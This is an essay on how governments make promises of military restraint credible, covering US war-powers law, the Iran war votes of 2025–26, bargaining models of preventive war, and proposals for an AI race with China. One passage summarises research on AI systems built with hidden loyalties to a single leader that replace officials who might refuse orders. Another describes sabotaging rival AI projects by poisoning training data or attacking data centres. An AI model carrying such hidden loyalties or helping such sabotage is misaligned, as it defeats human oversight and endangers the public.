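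Breaking a promise of restraint also differs from failing to carry out a threat, because a leader who attacks may win something that voters like, while one who backs down usually has nothing to show for it. In a survey experiment for *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues asked some respondents to judge a president who threatened to intervene in a conflict and then stayed out, and others to judge one who promised to stay out and then went in. Both presidents lost support, though according to a summary of the experiment, the one who backed down lost more. When Takei and Paolino repeated the study in 2023, they did not find the penalty for going in. The evidence that voters would punish a broken promise of restraint is therefore thin.

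Patell and Guest cite another experiment, by Takei (2025), as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. But that experiment measured a different effect, the damage to a country's reputation abroad. Americans who read that a Chinese military build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace trusted China's future commitments less than those who read only about the build-up. The effect was smaller for Japan, an American ally. So a government that breaks its word may lose the trust of foreigners, particularly in rival countries, but the experiment does not show that its own voters would object.

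A real penalty at home reassures a target only if the target knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada make this point about threats in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), and it applies equally to promises. A government that rigs its own elections may not believe that an American president fears losing one.

### What the law requires

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander of the armed forces. In 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. Under the resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the president can take another 30 days by certifying an "unavoidable military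 necessity".

The law also let Congress order a withdrawal at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that such measures can have legal force only if Congress sends them to the president, who can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, concludes that the 1973 law now serves more as political expression than as a binding restraint.

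Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. American aircraft and drones were still flying missions over Libya when the 60-day limit ran out in May 2011. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that these missions did not count as hostilities because the United States had no troops on the ground, its forces were in little danger, its part in the bombing campaign was limited, and the fighting was unlikely to escalate. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed, but President Obama accepted Koh's view.

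The Trump administration went further in November 2025, after two months of strikes on boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. An official told the Washington Examiner (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*) that the law had only ever been understood to cover "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews were too far from U.S. forces to hit back.

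Justice Department lawyers apply a similar test to decide whether an operation is large enough to be a war under the Constitution. The answer depends largely on whether the operation will expose American forces to serious danger for a long time. Under either test, an operation that puts few Americans at risk is less likely to need approval from Congress, however much harm it does to the other side. These rules therefore give the least protection to weak targets, which are the safest to attack.

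A separate law covers covert action, which means activity abroad to influence political, economic or military conditions in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. In an emergency the written version may follow his decision by up to 48 hours. Patell and Guest identify three exceptions:

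- In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight members, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on the two intelligence committees.
- If he gives no advance notice at all, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase over whose meaning Congress and the White House have long disagreed.
- After 180 days he can keep the full committees uninformed by stating that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

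In principle, an operation could stay secret from most of Congress indefinitely. The eight members who know can't discuss it publicly, so voters can't punish anyone for it. The law also exempts "traditional" military activities, and since 2018 Congress has counted secret military operations in cyberspace among them. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of the most sensitive cyber operations, but it can wait until up to 48 hours afterwards.

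### What Congress did about the strikes on Iran

When American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration said it did not need Congress's approval. Anderson (2025), in *The Law of Going to War With Iran*, had predicted two days earlier that the executive branch would probably take this view. The fighting ended long before the 60 days were up. The war that began on 28 February 2026 lasted much longer, and members of Congress forced repeated votes on it. The main ones were:

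| Date | Chamber | Votes for and against ending or limiting the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Senate | 47–53 |
| 30 April 2026 | Senate | 47–50 |
| 3 June 2026 | House | 215–208 |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate | 50–48 |
| 23 July 2026 | House | 214–208 |
| 23 July 2026 | Senate | 47–49 |
| 24 September 2026 | Senate | 49–50 |

Republicans held both chambers throughout. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026), the approaching 60-day deadline did little to move Republican senators. When it arrived on 1 May, Trump declared that the April ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities. PolitiFact called the argument novel and noted that fighting had continued periodically and that American warships were still patrolling the Strait of Hormuz. A podcast from the legal publication Lawfare discussed the administration's announcement that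 its first operation, Epic Fury, was complete and that another, Project Freedom, had begun. If each newly named operation restarted the 60-day clock, a president could keep fighting for years without congressional approval.

On 23 June the Senate approved the resolution that the House had passed three weeks earlier. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that two Republican senators were absent and that the White House dismissed the vote as having no legal force. Both chambers had passed measures against the fighting in Yemen in 2019 and against war with Iran in 2020, but those went to Trump, who vetoed them. This was the first concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to pass both chambers, but American aircraft were bombing Iran again within five days of the Senate vote.

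The resolution may still have had some value. Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that such measures can have legal effects without being laws. For example, a judge might treat one as evidence that the president was acting against the will of Congress. But judges have usually avoided deciding whether a war is legal, often by ruling that the people suing had no right to do so. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* that the advocacy group NIAC Action tried again on 24 September, asking a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. That afternoon the Senate rejected another resolution by one vote. Four Republicans voted for it, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

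Voters were less divided. In a mid-May poll cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 64 per cent said Trump had been wrong to go to war. In November they gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. But Anderson (2026) writes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that the Democrats will be well short of the votes to override a veto and will probably need some Republican help to pass anything.

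They will have more influence over money. On 3 December both parties were discussing a larger Pentagon budget in exchange for limits on spending for operations against Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding against Iran*. Trump had said the week before that he had funds for the campaign until about the end of January. He also said Democrats would turn "a total victory into a loss" if they stopped it, which suggests he took that possibility seriously.

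American institutions eventually made the war politically damaging for the president who started it, but much too slowly to protect Iran, whose supreme leader died on the first day. Most of the anger was about the war's harm to Americans. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* that Representative Pramila Jayapal, who sponsored the House resolution of 23 July, cited the deaths of troops and civilians and the price of fuel. Trump attacked during negotiations in both 2025 and 2026, but in 2025 the fighting was short and killed no American troops, and the main result in Congress was one failed Senate vote. This suggests that Americans punish presidents much more reliably for wars that hurt them than for broken assurances, so anything that makes war less harmful to Americans would leave a foreign government less protected.

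### Four ways AI could weaken these checks

#### Fewer soldiers at risk

Governments have already used remote weapons to avoid legal limits. Human pilots flew the drones over Libya and the Caribbean remotely. AI could let a few people run a much larger campaign, with aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that need little or no steering. If presidents keep measuring hostilities by the danger to American troops, they could argue that such a campaign never starts the 60-day clock. The Takshashila Institution thinks American technological dominance has already reduced the value of the clock, even with the 30-day extension.

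Uncrewed weapons don't prevent an enemy from hitting back, though. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran mostly from the air, and Iran struck back at American bases, killing troops. A president could count on a war without American deaths only if the enemy were very weak or the first attack destroyed its ability to respond.

#### Speed and secrecy

The main American raid of June 2025 was over in a night, well within the 48 hours the president has to report to Congress. Congress can't review an operation that short beforehand unless the president chooses to consult it. This problem predates AI, but AI might extend it to much larger operations if software can find targets and coordinate attacks in hours instead of weeks.

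Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, is more concerned about what happens after such an operation. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she argues that AI puts one kind of secrecy inside another. The public and most of Congress can't see the security agencies' classified work, and the agencies' own officials may not be able to see how an AI system reached its conclusions. Today an intelligence committee can summon an official and ask why he thought a building was a weapons factory. If he relied on a system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, he may be unable to explain, and his agency's lawyers may not have been able to either when they approved the strike.

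The difficulty Deeks describes already exists on a small scale, since militaries use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets. How serious it becomes will depend on whether engineers learn to explain these systems' conclusions and how much officers rely on the systems.

#### Laws written for human troops

The War Powers Resolution applies when a president introduces "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities. A drone squadron with pilots and mechanics is plainly part of the armed forces, but it is less clear whether software that disables a country's power grid from a server in Virginia is too. Replacement laws could have the same weakness. A 2014 bill that Patell and Guest examine would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last, or that he expects to last, more than a week. An AI-run first strike might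 involve no members of the armed forces and end the same day.

No president has yet argued publicly that an attack by autonomous software falls entirely outside the law. But the official who defended the boat strikes came close to that argument when he treated danger to servicemembers as the test of whether the law applies.

#### Officials who could refuse

A president needs other people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes don't. During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, President Gerald Ford ordered four waves of air strikes on Cambodia. He wrote in his memoirs that the Pentagon never carried out the fourth and never gave him a satisfactory explanation. The crew was already free when the fourth wave was due, so somebody in the chain of command had in effect spared Cambodia a punishment after it had complied.

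Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for cooperation. Leaders who seize power illegally have always had to persuade soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and civil servants could be built to obey one person, openly or through a loyalty hidden in the software, and a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself. The paper is about seizures of power at home, but a president with such systems would not need reluctant officers to attack another country either.

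This is a forecast about systems much more capable and more widely trusted than any that armies now use. Pentagon policy requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The forecast may also overstate what would be lost, because officials seldom refuse. In 2011, apparently, hardly anyone in the White House even mentioned the promise to Gaddafi.

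| Possible change | What has happened | What is forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer soldiers at risk | Presidents said that air and drone strikes were not "hostilities" (2011, 2025) | Long campaigns that put almost no Americans in danger |
| Speed and secrecy | Raids that ended before any report was due; AI help in choosing targets | Major attacks finished within hours, for reasons nobody can reconstruct |
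| Laws written for human troops | An official tied the 1973 law to danger to servicemembers | A claim that attacks by software are not covered at all |
| Officials who could refuse | Little so far, since people still give and carry out the orders | Systems loyal to one leader replace much of the chain of command |

### Rebuilding the checks

None of these changes is inevitable. Congress could define hostilities by the harm an operation does abroad instead of the danger to Americans, and state that the law covers autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest military and intelligence uses of AI much like covert action, so that the president would have to approve them personally and inform Congress. This would at least ensure that somebody outside the executive branch knew what the systems were for, although a new law would need to leave out the exceptions in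 the covert-action rules.

Such laws are hard to pass. Bills to strengthen Congress's control over war failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. Two more recent bipartisan bills would automatically cut off money for any military action that Congress had not authorised, but neither received a vote, according to Just Security, an online legal journal. A president would probably veto such bills, and the White House maintains that the 1973 law is unconstitutional. Still, Congress passed that law over a veto, during an unpopular war and with a president weakened by scandal.

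In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) argue that Congress should respond to Trump's defiance with firmer action. Its strongest tool is control over funding, because presidents must ask for more money and Congress can refuse by doing nothing. Withholding funds worked in 1973 and may work again in the coming weeks. But it works best against wars that are expensive to continue, and a short or largely automated campaign might need no extra funds. In that case, Congress would have to set its conditions earlier, when it pays for the computers and weapons that make the campaign possible.

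Engineers could also build some checks into the systems. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control the most capable ones. Military systems could require approval from several officials before an attack and keep a record that those officials can't alter. In some respects this would be an improvement, because software has no career to risk by refusing an order and can record every instruction it receives. Such a record would have answered Ford's question about the fourth strike.

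But a system that refuses illegal orders needs somebody's interpretation of the law. If it had used the executive branch's interpretation in 2011, it would have kept bombing Libya after the sixtieth day. So Congress might want a say in the rules such a system follows. Since *Chadha*, it cannot reserve a veto for one of its committees, so it would have to write the most important rules into law itself.

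## Demands that a rival stop developing advanced AI

If foreign governments can't count on Congress or the courts to restrain a United States with a commanding lead in AI, they may try to stop that lead from growing. American leaders may also ask rivals to give up competing. In both cases, one state wants another to halt its most advanced AI work, and a state that agrees may find it harder to refuse later demands.

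The demand for the Diaoyu Islands in the survey experiment was simpler, because giving them up would have left most American power intact. A country that stops developing AI while its rival continues may grow weaker every year. Czechoslovakia faced a similar problem over the Sudetenland, and Finland over Hanko. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell worked out when such a problem leads to war, even between governments that know each other's strength and would both prefer a deal.

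### Conceding a source of power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing territory. Each year one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory each side held the year before determines its chance of winning, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The second state still normally accepts the first demand, because the first state can make it small enough that granting it is better than fighting. The first state can make another demand the next year, and these "salami tactics" can eliminate the second state without a war.

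How far concessions go depends largely on how much a little extra territory improves the odds of winning a war. If it improves them a great deal, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If it makes little difference, the concessions stop at a roughly equal division. AI may be closer to the first case, because a country can use today's systems to build better ones.

War becomes possible when a small concession abruptly changes each side's odds of winning. Fearon suggests that a river, a mountain range or a line of fortifications might have this effect, and gives the Golan Heights as an example. The state that gains such ground can't believably promise not to use its new advantage, which creates a commitment problem. Finland's refusal to give up Hanko fits this pattern.

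Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same thing can happen when nobody concedes anything and one state is growing faster. A state that will be much stronger next year can offer its rival generous terms today, but it can't believably promise to keep them, because it will soon be able to break them without much risk. The rival fights if what it gets today, plus what it can believe it will get later, is worth less than fighting now. This is preventive war, which a state starts because it fears being weaker later. In Powell's account, the shift in power has to be large and fast.

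Powell also corrects a result from Fearon's 1996 model, in which even a tiny jump in a state's chance of winning can cause a war if both states care enough about the future. The result depends on Fearon's assumption that war causes a fixed loss, which is trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a share d of everything in dispute, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d). For a war that would destroy a fifth of the stake, that is at least 25 percentage points.

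### An illustration

In this invented example, two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. Both value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The target could resist the leader by force now, with a 0.4 chance of winning and keeping everything. Resisting would reduce its payoff by 1 whether it won or lost, so its expected payoff from resisting is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.

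The leader demands that the target halt its AI programme. In return, it can offer all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1, but next year it will give the target no more than the target could then get by fighting. If halting cuts the target's chance of prevailing to 0.1, fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The leader can therefore offer at most 1 in total, and the target refuses.

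If halting reduces the chance only to 0.37, the target can still secure 2.7 next year, worth 2.43 today. The leader can then offer up to 3.43, which is enough for a deal.

| Target's chance next year if it halts | What it could secure next year | Most the leader can offer today | Value of resisting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.70 | 3 | Deal possible |
| 0.37 | 2.7 | 3.43 | 3 | Deal possible |
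| 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 | Target refuses |

The dividing line is a chance of about 0.32. How fast the target's chance falls matters as much as how far. If the leader asked for ten partial halts, one a year, each lowering that chance by 0.03, the target would prefer a deal every time, even though its chance would still end up at 0.1.

A target will still concede much less if the concession affects its power. Fearon compares the two cases in a version of his model where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. With the discount and the cost of war used here, the target would give up a tenth of the total in the first year if territory had no effect on its chance of winning, but only a hundredth if it did.

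The example assumes that the leader can dictate next year's terms. Powell's test is more generous because it counts any promise that the leader would rather keep than fight to escape. Suppose the leader would also lose 1 by going to war. When the target's chance is 0.1, the leader would expect 8 from fighting next year, so it could credibly promise the target 2. The leader's best offer today then rises to 2.8, just short of the 3 that the target needs. By this test, a deal is possible if the target's chance stays above about 0.12. Between 0.12 and 0.32, the outcome depends on whether anything short of war can stop the leader from rewriting the bargain.

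So far the target has lost ground only by halting, but the leader's advantage may grow whatever the target does. The target then gains from refusing to halt only to the extent that its programme slows its decline. Suppose its chance will fall to 0.1 next year if it halts and to 0.15 if it carries on. Continuing the programme is then worth only 0.45 today, and the leader could easily give the target that much out of this year's benefit.

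Such a target would leave the race for little in return, but it has good reason to attack even if nobody demands anything of it. It can expect a payoff of at most 1.45 if it carries on peacefully, compared with 3 if it uses force now. A leader worried about an attack should focus less on whether its rival agrees to halt than on what the rival expects to happen to it afterwards.

### The laggard's threat to sabotage the leader

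The best-known proposal for a rival in this position is to threaten to sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". They expect rivals to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Their reason is that a state that alone controlled such a system might threaten every other state's survival, and so might a state that built one and lost control of it.

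"Superintelligence Strategy" was written partly in answer to a congressional commission that recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI in 2024. The paper argues that such a project would be easy to see from space and easy to attack, and that "China would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates". It describes how a rival could escalate, beginning with spying and moving on to secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The rival could then launch open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and after that fire missiles at data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

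Defending against all this would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage the data centre.

The scheme's threat is well developed, but its assurance is much weaker. Before stopping, American leaders would want to know that the sabotage would end and that China would not use the pause to overtake them. Hendrycks and colleagues address part of this by proposing that governments distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve customers, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also suggest off-switches under joint control.

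But they also recommend the kinds of sabotage that are hardest to detect. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so sabotage can look like an accident. This would also make China's restraint hard to confirm. If an American company complied and its next training run failed, its engineers might not know whether China had broken its word or they had made a mistake themselves. Karl Mueller's paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) approaches the subject from the defender's side. Secret attacks also make it harder to deter a saboteur, because a government must know whom to punish.

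In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and collects critics' objections to each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months.

| Claim | Main objections | Replies | Delaney's estimate |
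|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | Its nuclear weapons would probably still protect it | A small lead could compound into a decisive one | 70% |
| China will then sabotage American AI | It will fear retaliation, or expect to catch up | Governments take great risks to stay sovereign | 60% |
| The United States will back down | It may move its computers underground or think China is bluffing | Its computers are concentrated and vulnerable, and China may accept limits too | 60% |

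Delaney multiplies his estimates for the claims to get a chance of about 25 per cent that the standoff will happen as described. The figure is a rough personal judgment, and the claims are less independent than the multiplication implies. Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate.

Critics also object that nobody can say at what point AI development becomes unacceptable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving China an obvious moment to intervene. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, and they are probably more careful as a result. A rival that started with minor sabotage would also show the leader what it would not tolerate.

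That reply works better for deterrence than for compellence. The leading companies are already building ever larger systems, so China would have to make them stop or go back. A vague demand would weaken the assurance, because American leaders couldn't tell how much they had to give up for the sabotage to end.

The promise would be easier to believe if both countries stopped. In the illustration, a halt by both sides might leave the target's chance at 0.4, so it would have nothing to fear from next year's bargaining. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, each side should prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. Hendrycks and colleagues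 are less hopeful about voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, but they too expect states in a standoff to have reasons to accept inspection.

### The leader's offer to share the benefits

Some American advocates of staying ahead have proposed the opposite bargain, in which the leader offers its rivals benefits for dropping out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described one version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped that as more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would decide they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits.

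Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed something similar that June in *Situational Awareness*. He suggested that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful uses of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against the spread of the technology.

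These are side payments of the kind Sechser recommends, and Aschenbrenner adds an explicit assurance. But most of the benefits would come later. A country that depended on American AI for medicine or industry would need the United States to keep supplying it, having given up the programme that might have let it do without. Hawaii became dependent on American sugar buyers in much the same way. In the illustration, the leader can increase what it gives this year but can't guarantee what it will give in later years.

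A rival would have more reason to trust benefits it could keep. The leader couldn't easily take back working factories or medical discoveries, whereas it could cut off access to a model in its own data centres within minutes. But some of the most useful things to hand over, such as advanced chips or the models themselves, would also help the rival start competing again.

Aschenbrenner's offer would also come too late to prevent a last-ditch Chinese attack on American AI, which is part of its purpose. He would make it once the United States has clearly won, when China's chance of resisting successfully may be so small that it would accept almost any terms, much as the Baltic states did in 1939. The more dangerous period is earlier, when China can see its position worsening but can still do something about it. An offer made then would have to be more generous, because China would have more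 to give up.

Katzke and Futerman think the advocates' own language makes the danger worse. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance that democracies enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed. To the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the other great communist party lost power. An offer to share medicines would not ease its fear of losing power too.

In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei argued that restrictions on chip exports could decide whether one or two countries led in AI, and that a temporary lead might become lasting. He said he wanted to keep China from military dominance, not from AI's scientific and medical benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That would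 rule out some abuses at home, but China still wouldn't know what the United States would refrain from doing abroad. As the head of a company, Amodei also can't make such a promise for the government.

### The American lead, and the talks with China

Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads China in AI by six to nine months. At today's pace, that lead probably leaves China far from helpless, but it would matter more if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automation speeds up progress tenfold. A country that reached that point six months before its rival could make as much progress in those six months as would otherwise take five years.

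China might shorten that period by stealing American models, which Delaney considers possible even at a late stage. But it would still need computers to run them, and its shortage of chips might keep it behind. The roughly sevenfold gap in computing capacity may therefore be a better guide to how the balance will change than the gap in months.

The disagreement over how AI will develop therefore matters a great deal for the bargaining. If AI advances in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, each year will probably resemble the middle row of the table, where a deal is possible. A sudden leap would put the two countries in the bottom row.

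Beijing doesn't seem to be preparing for a leap in AI capability. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI can reach that level. A government with those doubts has less reason to attack American data centres. It also has less reason to halt its own AI development, since it would be giving up economic growth to avoid a danger it doesn't expect.

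Chinese officials generally speak of cooperation and rules, and none of their main proposals involves halting AI development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against uncontrolled competition between countries over AI, and that July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called for international cooperation in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). A country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that bind the leader, but these statements at least leave room for a bargain in which both sides accept limits.

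Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, CNAS reports. The first of these talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI again in November and to open a line of communication about it.

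The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one.

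These modest aims avoid the hardest problem, because neither side has to trust the other's future restraint to welcome news of an accident. If the warnings prove honest, each government will also gain some evidence that the other keeps its word, at little risk to itself. Libya and the Western powers built up to disarmament through small exchanges of that kind. But the American and Chinese negotiators are meeting as part of trade talks, and officials who negotiate tariffs may have little say over what either country's armed forces do with AI.

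### Why a preventive war may be unlikely

Fearon, whose model explains how a sudden shift in power can cause a war, doubts that AI will produce such a war between nuclear powers. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a much more capable state could not be sure of destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or of stopping those it missed. If he is right, a China that fell far behind would lose influence but could still deter an invasion. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose much of its power to act abroad but could still defend its own territory.

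War would also have to be less harmful than decline. By Powell's formula, a war that destroyed half of everything in dispute could begin in this way only if the shift in power took one side from certain victory to certain defeat. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, and a missile attack on American data centres would risk starting one. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government might expect to keep a limited attack from escalating, especially if it used conventional weapons or cyberattacks. The government might be right, but if it were wrong, its cities could be destroyed.

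China would also have to be confident that American AI was about to become decisive, and it might never have that confidence. CNAS points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or weapons at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. While the outcome remained in doubt, China could spend more on its own programme, spy on those ahead of it, or wait. Each would look safer than war in almost any given month.

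Governments have previously passed up opportunities to attack a rival while they were stronger. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States had a duty to choose the best moment to start a war. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, although it was far stronger than each at the time and expected its advantage to shrink.

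These cases are encouraging but not conclusive. Nuclear weapons threatened American invulnerability, not the American government's control of its own country, and some writers on AI expect the loser to face something worse than vulnerability. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead would be more dangerous than the arrival of AGI, so she would prefer faster and more open development. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

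The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and 2026, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. That suggests preventive attacks are most likely against targets that can do little in return, which makes an open Chinese attack on the United States improbable. Weaker countries that try to build advanced AI have more reason to worry.

It also barely covers secret sabotage, which costs less and which the attacker can deny. Delaney thinks China is much more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles, and points out that states already treat cyberattacks as normal. A campaign of cyberattacks could delay American AI without starting a war. But it would also give each government more reason to doubt the other's promises while their officials were still working out how to warn each other about accidents.

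## Proposals to make American restraint believable if its AI lead becomes decisive

A rival that leaves the AI race, or decides against attacking the leader, takes a risk on how the United States will behave once it is much stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how Washington could reduce that risk. They consider the case where AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its preferred outcomes on all other countries and keep doing so. They call using that advantage to threaten another state's survival "trampling", and by restraint they mean a decision not to do this. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believes in it may still start a preventive war.

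The United States could keep its lead and still be restrained in this sense. Patell and Guest recommend restraint for America's own benefit, since a war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if America won. Private companies build the most advanced systems, but Patell and Guest focus on the government because it can buy what the companies make and foreign officials may assume that it controls them. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American power.

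Two problems make a promise of restraint hard to believe. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made the country far richer, and other governments may no longer be strong enough to impose it. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change. Voters may elect someone more aggressive, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. An official's record of restraint is limited evidence of how they would act then, because nobody has yet held that much power.

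### A promise with a penalty

Patell and Guest adapt a 1997 model by Fearon into a simple game. The leading state's government is either restrained or aggressive, and only that government knows which. It can promise not to exploit its future advantage and accept a penalty, m, for breaking the promise. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting the advantage is worth V to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

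An aggressive government gets V − m if it breaks its promise and zero if it keeps the promise, so it holds back only if m is at least V. In the table, V is 100. The last two rows show what happens if the government loses m whether or not it keeps its promise.

| When the government pays | m | Result if it exploits its advantage | Result if it holds back | Aggressive government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
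| Only if it breaks its promise | 20 | 80 | 0 | Exploits |
| Only if it breaks its promise | 120 | −20 | 0 | Holds back |
| Whatever it does | 20 | 80 | −20 | Exploits |
| Whatever it does | 120 | −20 | −120 | Exploits |

With a penalty of 120, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so the penalty works even though the rival learns nothing about the government's intentions. With a penalty of 20, both would still make the promise, but the aggressive one would keep it only until it was strong enough to break it. A later shift in power could raise V to 1,000 or shrink the real burden of the penalty from 120 to 12.

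Political scientists say a government ties its hands when it sets up a penalty for itself if it breaks a promise. The usual example is a public promise backed by audience costs, meaning that voters or other governments would punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, since American voters may not mind a broken promise and foreign governments can punish the United States only if it still needs something from them. Conquest would still ruin the country's reputation, and the country could prosper from AI without ruling anyone, but they don't think these considerations would stop an aggressive government.

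### Costs that reveal nothing

A government can also try to prove its sincerity by spending money. It pays sunk costs immediately and installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, later. It pays both kinds regardless of what it goes on to do. Such spending can make a threat more believable, because a government that cared little about the dispute would not spend the money.

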